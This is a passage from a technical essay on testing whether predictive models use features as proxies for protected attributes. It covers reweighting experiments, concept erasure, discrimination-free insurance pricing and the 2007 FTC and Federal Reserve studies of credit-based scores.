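The choice between such methods can matter less than Tschantz's warning suggests when an auditor retrains a linear model. Holsteg and colleagues prove that if two erasers delete the same directions, a linear or logistic model retrained without a penalty on its coefficients makes identical predictions with either one. With a penalty, or without retraining, the predictions generally differ.

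However, these methods can all be wrong at once. If P is the only feature, a linear eraser must replace it with a constant, so the gap is 0 in both cases, as it is with shuffling. If the lender in case B also has the applicant's school, Q, from the earlier example, the eraser leaves only the difference between P and Q, because they are equally correlated with T. The retrained model predicts 0.45 + 0.12(P − Q), so its use of P falls from 0.24 to 0.12. Half of P's use would seem to come from its capacity, although Y depends only on P.

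Holsteg and colleagues designed SPLICE to avoid losing useful information. It removes the covariance with T but keeps the covariance with Y. This suits a firm that wants an accurate model, but an auditor doesn't know in advance whether P's link with Y should be kept. In case A with both P and Q, the direction to delete and the direction to keep are the same, so no linear eraser can do both. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) considers erasing T separately within each class of the prediction task. In an audit, this would carry the same risk as shuffling P within outcomes.

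Nonlinear models may still recover T after linear erasure. Some methods therefore train a neural network to predict T and change the embedding until the network fails, but *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that erasure is often incomplete and training can be unstable. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) instead removes nonlinear dependence in small steps and records how much useful information remains after each one. An auditor could retrain the firm's model at several of these steps to see whether its use of the embedding falls gradually or only near the end.

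### Features that reveal T only together

Removing P's capacity isn't enough if P reveals T in combination with another feature. Tschantz gives an extreme example. Suppose another feature, X₁, is 0 or 1 at random, like a coin toss, and P is the exclusive-or of T and X₁, so that P equals T when X₁ is 0 and the opposite of T when X₁ is 1. P and X₁ together reveal T exactly, though neither reveals anything about T on its own.

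Suppose Y depends on T as in case A. A model that receives both features can reconstruct T and predict 0.60 or 0.30. Changing P alone then moves the prediction by 0.30, up for half of the people and down for the rest. P and T are already independent, so the weights above all equal 1 and reweighting leaves the data unchanged. The model's use of P doesn't change either, so an auditor who relies on this test clears a feature that the model uses only to reconstruct T. Distribution repair and linear erasure would also leave the data unchanged, because there is nothing for them to remove.

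The solution is to make P independent of T among people with the same X′. The weight becomes

w = Pr[T=t | X′=x′] / Pr[T=t | P=p, X′=x′].

The auditor can estimate this with two models that predict T, one with P among its inputs and one without. In cases A and B, which have no other features, the formula gives 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and 0.5/0.1 = 5, as before. It fails in the exclusive-or example because P and X₁ determine T exactly. If the rule held for only 90% of people, the weights would again be 0.56 and 5, and the model's use of P would fall from 0.24 to 0 (ignoring its direction). With many features, the estimated probabilities can come close to 0, which gives a few people very large weights.

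Keeping only one T group works even in the exact example, because there are no differences in T left for any combination of features to reveal. But it removes the capacity of every feature at once, so the auditor learns about the features as a set and not about P in particular.

The algorithm also affects whether a combination matters. In another of Tschantz's examples, T is the product of two features, X₁ and X₂, and a third feature, X₃, equals that product plus random noise. A linear model can't multiply features, so it may use X₃ as a rough proxy for T. A model that can multiply may reconstruct T from X₁ and X₂ instead. The more powerful model is therefore less likely to use X₃ as a proxy for T, even though it is better at finding T.

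### Sharma's capacity test and feature adjuster

Sharma offers a lender's version of capacity removal, designed to keep a feature in the model after reducing what it reveals. It begins with the test described earlier, which looks for a feature's most revealing value or range. If the protected group makes up a share π of the population and the lender chooses a multiplier B for the odds, the test flags a feature when the group's share somewhere reaches

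Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

With B = 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population and 37% for one that makes up 3%. In cases A and B, 90% of people with P=1 have T=1, which multiplies the odds by only 9. The test would therefore not flag P in either case, even though P is a pure proxy in case A. With B lowered to 9, the test would flag P in both.

The test is good at finding capacity that doesn't show up in averages. In one simulation, a feature revealed group membership only in a narrow range in the middle of its values. Its correlation with membership was 0.02, but the group made up 78% of that range, compared with 20% overall. In the Adult data, being born in the United States had higher mutual information with being Asian or Pacific Islander than being born in the Philippines did. But only 1% of people born in the United States were in that group, compared with 95% of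 those born in the Philippines, and the test flagged only the Philippines.

Sharma's adjuster then adds a correction to each person's value of a flagged feature:

P_adjusted = P + g(X′).

The function g, a neural network or a set of decision trees, calculates the correction from the person's other features. Training minimises the largest group share that the adjusted feature reveals, plus a penalty on the size of the corrections. T is needed to train g but not to use it.

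In simulations where the protected group was 20% of the population, it made up 83% to 95% of the people with certain values of the flagged features. The adjuster reduced this share to 40% to 45% with a neural network, and to 24% to 28% with trees. When the feature was a strong predictor, the adjusted version kept 68% to 90% of what the original had added to the model's accuracy. In Californian census data, the test flagged education because one racial group, 12% of the population, made up 29% of the people with the least schooling. A neural network with a moderate penalty reduced this share to 16% and kept about three quarters of education's contribution to predicting income. Adding random noise reduced the share by less and removed nearly all of that contribution.

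The adjuster is less suitable for the experimental test. The retrained model receives X′ as well as the adjusted feature, so a model flexible enough to learn g could undo the correction and recover P exactly. The adjuster changes what P reveals by itself, but not what P and X′ reveal together. Sharma, whose employer funded the work and has applied for patents on it, acknowledges that the method addresses only single features. Cases A and B have no other features, so the correction would be the same for everyone and remove nothing.

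### Checks to report

To measure how well the altered features still predict T, the auditor should use a model at least as flexible as the firm's algorithm, give it all the features together and test it on people it wasn't trained on. Testing on new people matters because *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that linear guardedness is guaranteed only for the data used to fit the eraser. Feldman and colleagues measure prediction by the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates in the two T groups. This rate is 10% for P in cases A and B, and should be close to 50% after a successful removal. If P is the only feature under test, other features may still legitimately predict T, so the auditor should compare the error rates with and without P.

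The shuffling trick from Hamdan and colleagues adapts well to this purpose. The auditor shuffles P across everyone, applies the removal method, and then tries to predict T from the result. Any success means that the method is adding information about T. Subtracting the group mean fails this check even when shuffling leaves P equal to 1 for 51% of one group and 49% of the other. The new values are 0.49 and −0.51 in the first group and 0.51 and −0.49 in the second, so they again identify everyone's group.

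The auditor should also compare the outcome gap within each T group before and after the removal. The gap should stay at 0 in case A and 0.24 in case B. This check exposes two of the failures in the first table. Shuffling within outcomes raises the gap from 0 to 0.23 for T=1 in case A, and flipping values reduces it in case B. When the model has other features, the auditor should hold them fixed too.

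The auditor should report the effective sample size, the largest weight and the number of people whose P and T differ. Weon and Kang recommend that auditors publish an adjusted result together with what was lost by adjusting, and that they withhold a conclusion when the evidence can't support one. With a feature like "Husband", where one woman would stand in for 6,500 people, the auditor should report that the experiment can't give an answer.

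## When the two tests agree and when they part

Tschantz expects the two tests to agree when T accounts for the association between P and Y, because removing the association between P and T should then also remove the one between P and Y. He gives this only as an intuition, but there is a short proof for reweighted data.

### The proof

Take a model that receives only P. With enough data, an algorithm trained for accuracy learns the average outcome at each value of P. In the original data, this average is

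E[Y | P=p] = Σₜ Pr[T=t | P=p] × E[Y | P=p, T=t],

where the sum runs over the T groups. P appears in both factors. The first is what P reveals about T, and the second is how the outcome varies with P within a T group.

Reweighting changes only the first factor. It makes each T group as common at every value of P as it is in the whole population, so the retrained model learns

h(p) = Σₜ Pr[T=t] × E[Y | P=p, T=t].

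If T screens off P from Y, the second factor is the same for every p, so h(p) doesn't vary with p. P then can't improve the predictions, and an algorithm that uses features only to improve predictions will drop it. In case A, h(p) is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.45 for both values of P. In case B, it is 0.57 for P=1 and 0.33 for P=0, as before.

When P is binary, h(1) − h(0) is the average of the outcome gaps within the T groups, weighted by group size. An auditor could calculate that from the original data without training a model. For an algorithm that only learns the average outcome, the experimental test is therefore a version of the observational one that takes more computation.

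### What the proof assumes

Every combination of P and T has to occur in the data, or E[Y | P=p, T=t] is undefined for the missing ones. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, give the example of a feature that records a degree from a girls' college. No men have one, so the data contain no outcomes for men with that value. If that is the only gap, the insurer can put all the weight on women when it averages. If another value of the feature is a degree from a boys' college, no choice of weights works, and the simplest solution is to drop the feature. The insurer could also assume that sex makes the same difference at every college, but it couldn't check this.

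This assumption also explains the role of the second condition that Tschantz finds in Prince and Schwarcz's account, that T must still predict Y when P is fixed. If T screens off P, P predicts Y, and every combination of T and P occurs, then the outcome must differ between T groups in the same way at every value of P, so the second condition holds automatically. The condition matters only when some combinations are missing, as in the visa example, where nationality determines who needs a visa.

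T also has to be recorded correctly. Random errors in the record leave the same spurious gap in both tests, so both give the same wrong answer.

If the model receives other features, the auditor has to make P independent of T among people with the same X′, using the second weighting formula from the previous section. The retrained model then learns

Σₜ Pr[T=t | X′=x′] × E[Y | P=p, T=t, X′=x′],

which doesn't vary with p if T and X′ together screen off P. Weights that ignore X′ don't guarantee this, because P may still reveal T in combination with another feature.

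When the model has other features, the algorithm also has to be flexible enough to learn how the outcome depends on them. If default becomes common only above a certain level of debt, for example, a linear model can't represent the jump. It may use zip code to correct part of the error if heavily indebted people live in particular areas. It could still use zip code after the reweighting, even though zip code adds no information about default once each borrower's debt and race are known.

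### The same formula in Pope and Sydnor's method

Other researchers have arrived at h(p) while trying to build models without proxies. Pope and Sydnor train a model with T among its inputs and then make every prediction as if T had its average value. In a linear model, this equals the average prediction over the T groups, which is h(p). In a logistic model the two differ, and h(p) is still the average prediction.

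Pope and Sydnor illustrate the method with data from the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system, which US states use to identify unemployed people who are likely to use up their benefits. The states' models can use information such as education and previous industry, but not age, race or sex. Pope and Sydnor report that their method can eliminate proxy effects with less loss of accuracy than banning the contentious features would cause.

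Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, apply the method to predicting which defendants will miss their court dates if released before trial. Their invented example has 50 Black and 50 white defendants, and 80% of the Black defendants and 30% of the white ones have a criminal record. In a regression without race, a record raises the predicted risk by 70.7 percentage points. Including race reduces this to 54.1 points. The difference is the product ck from Cochran's formula. One factor is the 33.0 points that being Black adds to the predicted risk, and the other is the 50.5 points by which defendants with a record are more likely to be Black than those without one.

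In this example, a record raises the risk by 66.6 points among white defendants and, the other figures imply, by 37.5 points among Black defendants. The result therefore depends on how one averages these two effects.

| Method | Effect of a record on predicted risk | Share of the original effect due to race |
|---|---|---|
| Leave race out | 0.707 | – |
| Include race in the regression | 0.541 | 24% |
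| Reweight so that records don't reveal race | 0.521 | 26% |
| Train on white defendants only | 0.666 | 6% |

Reweighting counts each group in proportion to its size. The regression gives the white group slightly more influence, because whether a defendant has a record varies more within that group. Yang and Dobbie propose training on white defendants only as a second solution, partly because criminal records may reflect biased policing of other groups. An auditor who used that solution as a test would find that race explained very little.

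None of this makes the groups' average predictions equal. In the example, including race and then averaging it out only reduces the average predicted risk of Black defendants from 0.67 to 0.64, because they still have more criminal records. But in real data from New York City, Yang and Dobbie found that both of their solutions substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained, compared with commonly used algorithms. In *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement*, Altenburger and Ho studied the use of consumer data to target food-safety inspections, which can disproportionately harm Asian establishments. They concluded that Pope and Sydnor's method may be of limited help.

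### Discrimination-free insurance prices

Lindholm and colleagues give insurers the same formula and describe Pope and Sydnor's procedure as essentially the same as their own. Their example is an invented health insurance portfolio in which women make up 45% of policyholders but 85% of smokers. The table shows the number of claims per policyholder.

| | Women | Men | Sex ignored | Sex averaged out |
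|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.241 | 0.167 | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 0.214 | 0.159 | 0.176 | 0.184 |
| Difference | 0.027 | 0.007 | 0.053 | 0.016 |

An insurer that ignores sex charges smokers for 0.053 more claims than non-smokers. If it averages over sex, the difference falls to 0.016. So 70% of the apparent effect of smoking arises because smokers were mostly women, who made more claims whether or not they smoked. If women had smoked less than men, ignoring sex would have understated the effect of smoking.

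Lindholm and colleagues justify the formula by imagining a population in which T is independent of all the features, but the outcome depends on T and the features as it does now. If P is the only feature, this is the reweighted population of the experimental test. If there are other features, their version also removes the association between X′ and T, so it averages over Pr[T=t] instead of Pr[T=t | X′=x′]. If the outcome is independent of P given T and X′, P drops out of both versions.

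They also let the insurer choose the weights for the average. In the example, the averaged prices cover only 110.77 of the 112 expected claims. The insurer can close the gap by giving women a weight of 48.3% instead of 44.8%. But an auditor who adjusted the weights would get a different estimate of how much P matters, unless P's effect was the same in every group. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes a premium that departs further from a simple average. In its example, the premium approaches and then exceeds the riskier group's price as a policyholder's own riskiness increases, which no fixed average of the two groups' prices could do.

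At the other extreme, T adds no information once the features are known. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) points out that the averaged price then equals the price that ignores T. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) regards such a model as free of discrimination. Case B is an example. Real portfolios can differ. Bayes Business School's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* reports a motor insurance portfolio in which standard pricing models would charge young members of one ethnic minority more than they would pay if ethnicity had no direct or indirect effect on prices.

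### Subtracting group means in linear regression

For linear regression, the agreement between the tests extends to another way of removing capacity. Subtracting the group mean from every feature, and then training without T, gives exactly the same coefficients as training on the original features with T. To see why, start with the regression that includes T:

Y = a + bP + gX′ + cT + e.

Write each feature as its average in the person's T group plus the person's distance from that average, so that P = P̄ₜ + P̃ and X′ = X̄′ₜ + X̃′. Then

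Y = bP̃ + gX̃′ + (a + bP̄ₜ + gX̄′ₜ + cT) + e.

The expression in brackets depends only on T. P̃ and X̃′ average 0 in both T groups, so they are uncorrelated with the bracketed expression, and least squares makes them uncorrelated with e. A regression of Y on P̃ and X̃′ alone therefore gives the coefficients b and g. This is the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. If T has more than two groups, the first regression needs a separate term for each additional group.

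The auditor has to subtract the means from all the features, including those not suspected of being proxies. Suppose the lender in case A also has a feature R that equals T for 90% of people. P and R tend to be wrong about the same people, with a correlation of 0.5 within each T group. If the auditor adjusts both features, both get a coefficient of 0, but if the auditor adjusts only P, R gets 0.26 and P gets −0.13, because the model then uses R to stand in for T and P to correct R's errors.

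### Case C: the converse fails

If T screens off P, an accurate algorithm will drop P after the reweighting. The reverse isn't true, as a third invented case shows. In case C, T and P have the same distribution as in cases A and B, but P has opposite effects in the two T groups.

| | Rate of Y=1 where P=0 | Rate of Y=1 where P=1 | Outcome gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| T=0 | 30% | 50% | 0.20 |
| T=1 | 80% | 60% | −0.20 |
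| Everyone, original data | 35% | 59% | 0.24 |
| Everyone, reweighted data | 55% | 55% | 0 |

The overall gap is 0.24, as in the other two cases. The experimental test gives the same result as in case A, because the model stops using P once P no longer reveals T. But T does not screen off P, since P predicts the outcome in both groups.

A model without T can't use P's own predictive power, because whether P=1 means a higher or a lower risk depends on the person's T. P helps this model only by revealing T, so the experimental test better explains why the model uses P. An auditor who relied on the observational test might miss this and conclude that P was legitimate because it had predictive power of its own. The observational result would matter more if the firm were allowed to use T.

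The exact zero depends on the two groups being the same size. If T=1 for 30% of people and the rates in the table stayed the same, the reweighted gap would be 0.7 × 0.20 − 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.08. The model would still use P to some extent after the reweighting.

When P is binary, the tests can disagree in this way only if P raises the outcome rate in one group and lowers it in another. If all the gaps within groups have the same sign, their average is zero only if every gap is zero.

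In case C, a regression on P and T gives P a coefficient of 0 and T a coefficient of 0.30, exactly as in case A, so it doesn't reveal the problem. Adding the product of P and T reveals it, because the product gets a coefficient of −0.40. Retraining the model on each T group separately also reveals it, because the model's use of P is then 0.20 in one group and −0.20 in the other.

### Different causes, same data

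Neither test can establish what caused the patterns in the data. Suppose a health insurer is not allowed to use a certain lung condition (T) to predict claims (Y), but does use the area where people live (P). The data could look like case A because people with the condition move to the area to be near a specialist clinic, or because polluted air there causes the condition.

Exactly the same records can result whether people moved for the clinic or pollution causes the condition. In the first case, living elsewhere would not have changed their claims. In the second, growing up elsewhere would have reduced a person's chance of a claim from 57% to 33%. A learning algorithm receives only the records, so it would build the same model in either case and respond the same way to any reweighting. Both tests would show that the model used the area entirely because it revealed the condition.

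That finding is correct under both explanations, because the reason the algorithm uses the area depends on the data, not on how the data arose. The cause could still matter in deciding whether the insurer should be allowed to charge by area. To learn the cause, the auditor would need further evidence, such as whether people moved to the area before or after they became ill.

Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro made the same point about fairness measures in 2016, using two scenarios with identical data but different causal structures. Data alone therefore can't show whether a feature meets a causal definition of a proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues, for example, count a feature as a proxy only if it is downstream of T in a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. By this definition, the area would be a proxy if people moved there for the clinic, but not if pollution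 there caused the condition.

Tschantz finds that this requirement conflicts with the common view that a proxy is something that predicts T. His counterexample is an employer that wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs and uses willingness to gather shopping carts as a proxy, as Walmart did. Willingness to gather carts and healthcare costs don't cause each other, but good health increases the first and lowers the second.

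Lindholm and colleagues show that their averaged price, h(p), has a causal meaning if three assumptions hold: T affects both P and Y, P may affect Y, and nothing else affects more than one of the three. Then h(p) is the average outcome that would result from setting everyone's P to p. This interpretation is correct for the clinic, where the area's effect on claims and the difference between the averaged prices are both 0, but not for pollution, where the difference is still 0 but the effect is 0.24. Lindholm and colleagues stress that their formula removes the statistical link between P and T either way.

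Unmeasured causes create a similar problem. In case B, the area might predict claims because it affects people's health, or because it reflects income the insurer never recorded. Johnson (2016) and two co-authors argue that a proxy's role depends on how the data arose, and that fairness can be defined precisely only when all the relevant variables are observed.

### What retraining adds

The experimental test adds evidence about how the firm's own algorithm responds to capacity. The next table compares least squares with the ridge regression and scorecard from earlier sections. The ridge penalty is 0.05, and the scorecard gives 10 points to any feature with an outcome gap of at least 0.10. Each entry shows the use of P before and after the reweighting.

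| | Least squares | Ridge regression | Scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.24 → 0 | 0.20 → 0 | 10 → 0 points |
| Case B | 0.24 → 0.24 | 0.20 → 0.20 | 10 → 10 points |
| Halfway population | 0.24 → 0.12 | 0.20 → 0.10 | 10 → 10 points |
| Case C | 0.24 → 0 | 0.20 → 0 | 10 → 0 points |

For least squares, the experiment only confirms what the auditor could have calculated. For the scorecard in the halfway population, it shows that the points stay the same, which the auditor would not have known from the data alone.

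The experimental test has an advantage over training with and without T when the algorithm is ridge regression, which divides the weight between P and T when it receives both. In the experimental test the algorithm never receives T, so P's coefficient falls by exactly 100% in case A and 0% in case B. Pope and Sydnor's method also trains with T, so it isn't equivalent to the experiment when the algorithm has a penalty. In case A, ridge regression trained with T still gives P a coefficient of 0.06, and averaging T out afterwards doesn't change that.

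### Towards a definition

Tschantz left open how to define mathematically when a proxy's capacity to stand in for a protected attribute causes a model to use it. This is difficult because both the cause and the effect are relationships.

The only earlier work Tschantz found on this kind of causation is Christopher Hitchcock's 1996 probabilistic theory of second-order causation. Hitchcock wanted to make sense of functional explanations in evolutionary biology, such as the claim that animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. Here, a causal relationship (hearts pump blood) helps cause an attribute (having a heart). Proxies differ because an association has to cause a causal relationship. Tschantz thinks Hitchcock's approach could be adapted, but doesn't adapt it himself. The three adaptations below are proposals, not established definitions.

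The first takes from probabilistic theories the idea that a cause makes its effect more likely. Capacity would cause use if

Pr[the model uses P | do(capacity)] > Pr[the model uses P | do(no capacity)],

where the probabilities are over training runs. This suits algorithms such as lasso, which may keep P in one run and drop it in the next. If an algorithm kept P in 80% of runs with capacity and 30% without, capacity would be a cause of its use even though P sometimes remained without it. But a yes-or-no measure would miss a model that used P half as much after losing its capacity.

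The second adaptation uses influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with extra nodes for decisions and payoffs. An observation has value of information if an optimal decision-maker would do better with it than without it. Here the decision is the prediction and the payoff is its accuracy, so the value of P is how much it reduces the average squared error.

| | Value of P in the original data | Value of P if T is also known | Value of P after reweighting, T unknown |
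|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.0144 | 0 | 0 |
| Case B | 0.0144 | 0.0052 | 0.0144 |
| Case C | 0.0144 | 0.0036 | 0 |

The second column corresponds to the observational test and the third to the experimental one, so the table separates all three cases. The second column is informative only in whether a value is zero. In case B, P's usefulness has nothing to do with T, but the value still falls by 64% when T is known because T supplies some of the same information as P. This definition also covers only part of the chain from capacity to usefulness to use, because a real algorithm, unlike an optimal decision-maker, may not use everything that is useful.

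The third adaptation covers the whole chain. Some causal graphs have a second layer of nodes for mechanisms, the rules by which each variable depends on its causes. When T influences P and both influence Y, one node represents the distribution of T, another how P depends on T, and another how Y depends on P and T. The trained model is also a mechanism, since it determines how Ŷ depends on P. It depends on the other mechanisms through the training data. An arrow from the mechanism for P to the model means that changing how P depends on T would change what the algorithm learns.

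An arrow alone is not enough to establish capacity-induced use. In case B, ridge regression gives P a coefficient of 0.20. If P=1 were true of only 10% of people, the coefficient would fall to 0.154, because the penalty has more effect on a feature that varies less. The mechanism for P would have affected the model, but not through P's capacity. The definition should therefore keep the overall distribution of P fixed and change only its dependence on T:

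capacity-induced use = U(Pr[T] × Pr[P | T] × Pr[Y | P, T]) − U(Pr[T] × Pr[P] × Pr[Y | P, T]).

U is the average use of P by models that the firm's algorithm trains on data from the distribution in brackets. With least squares, capacity-induced use is 0.24 in case A, 0 in case B, 0.12 in the halfway population and 0.24 in case C. A negative value means capacity made the algorithm use P less. The reweighting experiment estimates capacity-induced use directly.

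The definition becomes less clear when P and T have a common cause. In the Walmart example, suppose the employer's model predicts absences from work (Y), which also depend on good health. We could remove the capacity of willingness to gather carts to act as a proxy by imagining that good health no longer made people more willing. Willingness would then stop predicting absences. Reweighting instead makes willingness independent of healthcare costs but preserves its link with absences among workers with the same costs. We would attribute all of the model's use of willingness to that capacity under the first change, but only part of it under reweighting. Reweighting is closer to the question of proxy use, because the first change also removes information about health that healthcare costs don't capture.

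## Both tests applied to credit and insurance scores

In 2003, the US Congress ordered the FTC and the Federal Reserve Board to study how credit data affect minorities and other protected groups. The FTC studied the credit-based scores that car insurers use, the Board studied the scores that lenders use, and both reported in the summer of 2007. Each agency fitted models that controlled for T, as in the observational test. Each also ran a simple form of the experimental test by training a model on white customers only, so that no feature could reveal race.

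Commercial scoring models are trade secrets, so neither agency could retrain one. Both built their own models using procedures similar to the industry's. They trained only one model in each setting, whereas the full experiment would train several and measure how much they vary.

### Insurance scores with and without controls

The FTC obtained policy data for 2000 and 2001 from five insurers that together held 27% of the US car insurance market, according to three of its five commissioners (Majoras, Kovacic and Rosch, 2007, *Statement of Chairman Deborah Platt Majoras, Commissioner William E. Kovacic*). Insurers don't record race, so FTC staff took it from Social Security records, a list of Hispanic surnames and census data.

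The FTC then estimated how much of the scores' effect on each group came through race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income:

1. Predict each customer's claims from the usual risk factors, such as age and driving history, without a credit score.
2. Add the score, and see how the average prediction for each group changes.
3. Fit the model again with race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income included, and take only the score's effects from it.
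4. Put these effects into the model from step 2, rescale the predictions to match total claims, and compare the groups again.

This is close to Pope and Sydnor's method, because race helps to estimate the score's effects but plays no part in the predictions.

| Change in predicted claims from using scores | African Americans | Hispanics | Asians | Non-Hispanic whites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score effects from the model without controls | +10.0% | +4.2% | −4.9% | −1.6% |
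| Score effects from the model with controls | +8.9% | +3.5% | −4.8% | −1.4% |

The three controls accounted for about 11% of the increase for African Americans and 17% of the increase for Hispanics. The FTC added all three at once, so these figures don't show how much race alone accounted for.

Results for other rating factors were similar. The FTC's measure of an area's risk raised predicted claims for African Americans by 5.4% without the controls and 4.7% with them. For Hispanics, the increase fell from 3.3% to 2.2%, a larger proportional fall than the one for credit scores.

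The overall figures don't show differences between types of cover. The next table gives the ratio of risk between customers in the lowest and highest tenths of scores. The last column shows how much the ratio's excess over 1 changed.

| Type of cover | Relative risk without controls | Relative risk with controls | Change in the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to other people's property | 1.70 | 1.73 | +4% |
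| Injury to other people | 2.20 | 2.10 | −8% |
| Collision | 2.03 | 1.93 | −10% |
| Comprehensive | 1.95 | 1.74 | −22% |

The FTC urges caution about the large fall for comprehensive cover, which pays for theft among other things. The FTC's measure of area risk came from accident claims and was a poor guide to theft. African Americans and Hispanics are more often victims of car theft, so the race variables probably reflected differences in theft between neighbourhoods. An insurer with good data on theft would already have that information in X′ and would probably see a smaller fall.

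For property damage, the score's effect grew slightly but statistically significantly when the FTC added the controls. If scores were standing in for race, the effect should have shrunk. African American customers had lower scores on average, but their property damage claims were about 7% lower than those of white customers with the same score, though this difference could be due to chance. Leaving race out would therefore make a low score look slightly less risky than it is. The Federal Reserve Board found a much clearer case of this with age.

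Little of the scores' predictive power seems to come from standing in for income, because income barely predicts claims. Customers in low-income neighbourhoods had claims within 5% of those in high-income neighbourhoods for every type of cover except comprehensive, where theirs were 16% higher. Morris, Schwarcz and Teitelbaum likewise concluded that insurance scores were not a proxy for income in the records they studied. But both studies measured income indirectly, and a poor measure of T tends to hide a proxy effect.

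### The FTC's race-neutral scores

For its second approach, the FTC built new scores from people's credit records. An automated procedure picked the 15 items, out of 180, that best predicted claims and calculated a weight for each. The staff ran the procedure first without data on race, then with controls for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income, and finally on non-Hispanic white customers only.

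The version with controls chose 13 of the same 15 items. Eight of the white-only version's items were new, but they covered the same subjects, such as missed payments, recent applications for credit, heavy debts and the age of the credit record. When a procedure chooses among 180 overlapping items, a small change in the data can make it replace one item with a similar one. An auditor who compared only the lists would therefore greatly overstate the difference between the models.

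All three scores predicted claims about equally well. They also distributed African Americans, Hispanics and whites across the range of scores in nearly the same way, but the white-only version gave Asians somewhat lower scores. If a score got much of its predictive power by revealing race, training it only on white people should have changed it more than this.

Congress had also asked for a score that predicted equally well but differed less between groups. The FTC tried favouring items that predicted claims but not race. The resulting score contained no items about missed payments. It put 14% of African Americans in the lowest tenth, compared with 27% for the original version, but it predicted claims much less accurately. This doesn't show that the omitted items were proxies, because an item can differ greatly between racial groups, as the sickle-cell test does, and still predict the outcome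 without standing in for race.

### The dissent over the data

The commissioners voted 4–1 to issue the report (FTC, 2007). Leibowitz, who voted in favor, noted in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Jon Leibowitz* (2007) that most of the data came from insurers that had chosen to take part. He thought the analysis countered the idea that insurers use scores "principally as a proxy" for race, which is a weaker claim than that scores are not a proxy at all.

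Harbour (2007), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour*, objected that the FTC could have compelled insurers to provide data under oath, as it had done in its studies of petrol prices and generic drugs. Nobody could trace the records the FTC received to particular companies, so its staff could not check whether the selection was biased. Minorities and poor people were under-represented, so the staff had to give them extra weight. Many policyholders had never had a score calculated. For some people, race was only a probability based on the census block where they lived. Harbour concluded that the true proxy effect might be larger than the FTC's estimate.

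Majoras and colleagues replied that in March 2007 the insurers had given written assurances about the data. The insurers also didn't know their customers' race, so they could not have selected records to produce a particular result about race. A separate set of claims data from most major insurers showed the same relationship between scores and risk. Majoras and colleagues agreed that the race data were imprecise but knew of nothing better.

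The second set of claims supports the finding that scores predict risk, but it doesn't show whether they do so by standing in for race. Harbour's suspicion about this is reasonable, because random errors in recorded race make a proxy look more legitimate than it is.

However, such errors can't plausibly make insurance scores mainly a proxy for race, because scores don't reveal race well enough. Of the African Americans in the FTC's data, 26% were in the lowest tenth of scores and 3% in the highest. If they made up 12% of all customers, they would be about 31% of the lowest tenth and 4% of the highest. Before the FTC took scores into account, African Americans' injury claims were 48% higher than those of white customers. If scores predicted these claims only by revealing who was African American, the lowest tenth would be about 1.13 times as risky as the highest. Even if errors had hidden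 half of the racial difference, the ratio would be about 1.26, compared with the actual ratio of 2.20.

### Two ways to make a credit score race-neutral

The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) used a nationally representative sample of people, drawn at random from the files of TransUnion, one of the three national credit agencies. It used their credit records from June 2003 and December 2004. Most of the analysis covered 232,467 people, with race, sex and age taken mainly from Social Security records. The outcome was whether a person fell at least 90 days behind on a payment in the 18 months between the two dates.

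TransUnion supplied 312 credit characteristics for each person, such as the number of late payments and the average age of their accounts. The Board divided people into three groups, each with its own scorecard: those with no more than two accounts, those with a serious blemish on their record, and everyone else. An algorithm built each scorecard by repeatedly adding the characteristic that best separated good payers from bad, and stopped when the improvement became too small. The final score was a person's percentile, from 0 to 100.

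The Board then estimated the model again in what it called demographically neutral environments. If a characteristic's weights differ from those in the neutral environment, the characteristic has a "differential effect". The Board used two kinds of neutral environment:

- In the one-group environment, the algorithm sees only non-Hispanic white people.
- In the environment with indicator variables, the algorithm sees everyone and also receives their race, which moves everyone in a group up or down by the same amount. The Board left race out again when it calculated the scores.

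In the original model, Black people's mean score was 28.3 points below white people's. It rose by only 0.1 point in each of the two race-neutral models. Scores changed by five points or more for about 2% of people. Both race-neutral models predicted repayment as well as the original did.

The Federal Reserve Board attributes this mainly to the weak links between the credit characteristics and race. None of the characteristics in its model had a correlation above 0.1 with any racial or ethnic group. Characteristics that each predict race weakly can predict it better in combination, as the 28-point gap suggests, but comparing whole scores accounts for this.

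Percentile scores also hide any change that leaves the ranking intact. If removing capacity halved every weight in a model, no score would change. In the halfway population from earlier sections, for example, a model with P alone loses half its use of P, but people with P=1 still rank as riskier than people with P=0. An auditor should therefore look at the weights as well as the scores. The Board did so and found only minor differences between the original and race-neutral models. It also found little evidence of a differential effect by sex.

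### Re-estimating the weights or redeveloping the model

In re-estimation, the auditor keeps the characteristics used in the original model and calculates new weights for them. In redevelopment, the auditor repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of characteristics.

Re-estimation makes the change in each weight easy to see, but it can't find a characteristic that the original model left out. If a characteristic's link with T partly offsets its own link with repayment, the algorithm might exclude it as too weak. In a neutral environment the characteristic would be stronger, and the algorithm might select it. The Board's 2007 report checked for this by adding the excluded characteristics to the neutral models one at a time, and found little. Board economists later redeveloped the whole model in eight neutral environments, three for age, three for sex and two for race.

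Two characteristics that were missing from a scorecard in the original model appeared there in both race-neutral versions. The share of a person's total credit limit in use replaced the same measure for credit cards and other revolving accounts only. The number of accounts with late payments in the past 18 months replaced the number for the past 12 months. These look like the chance swaps between closely related characteristics in the FTC's models.

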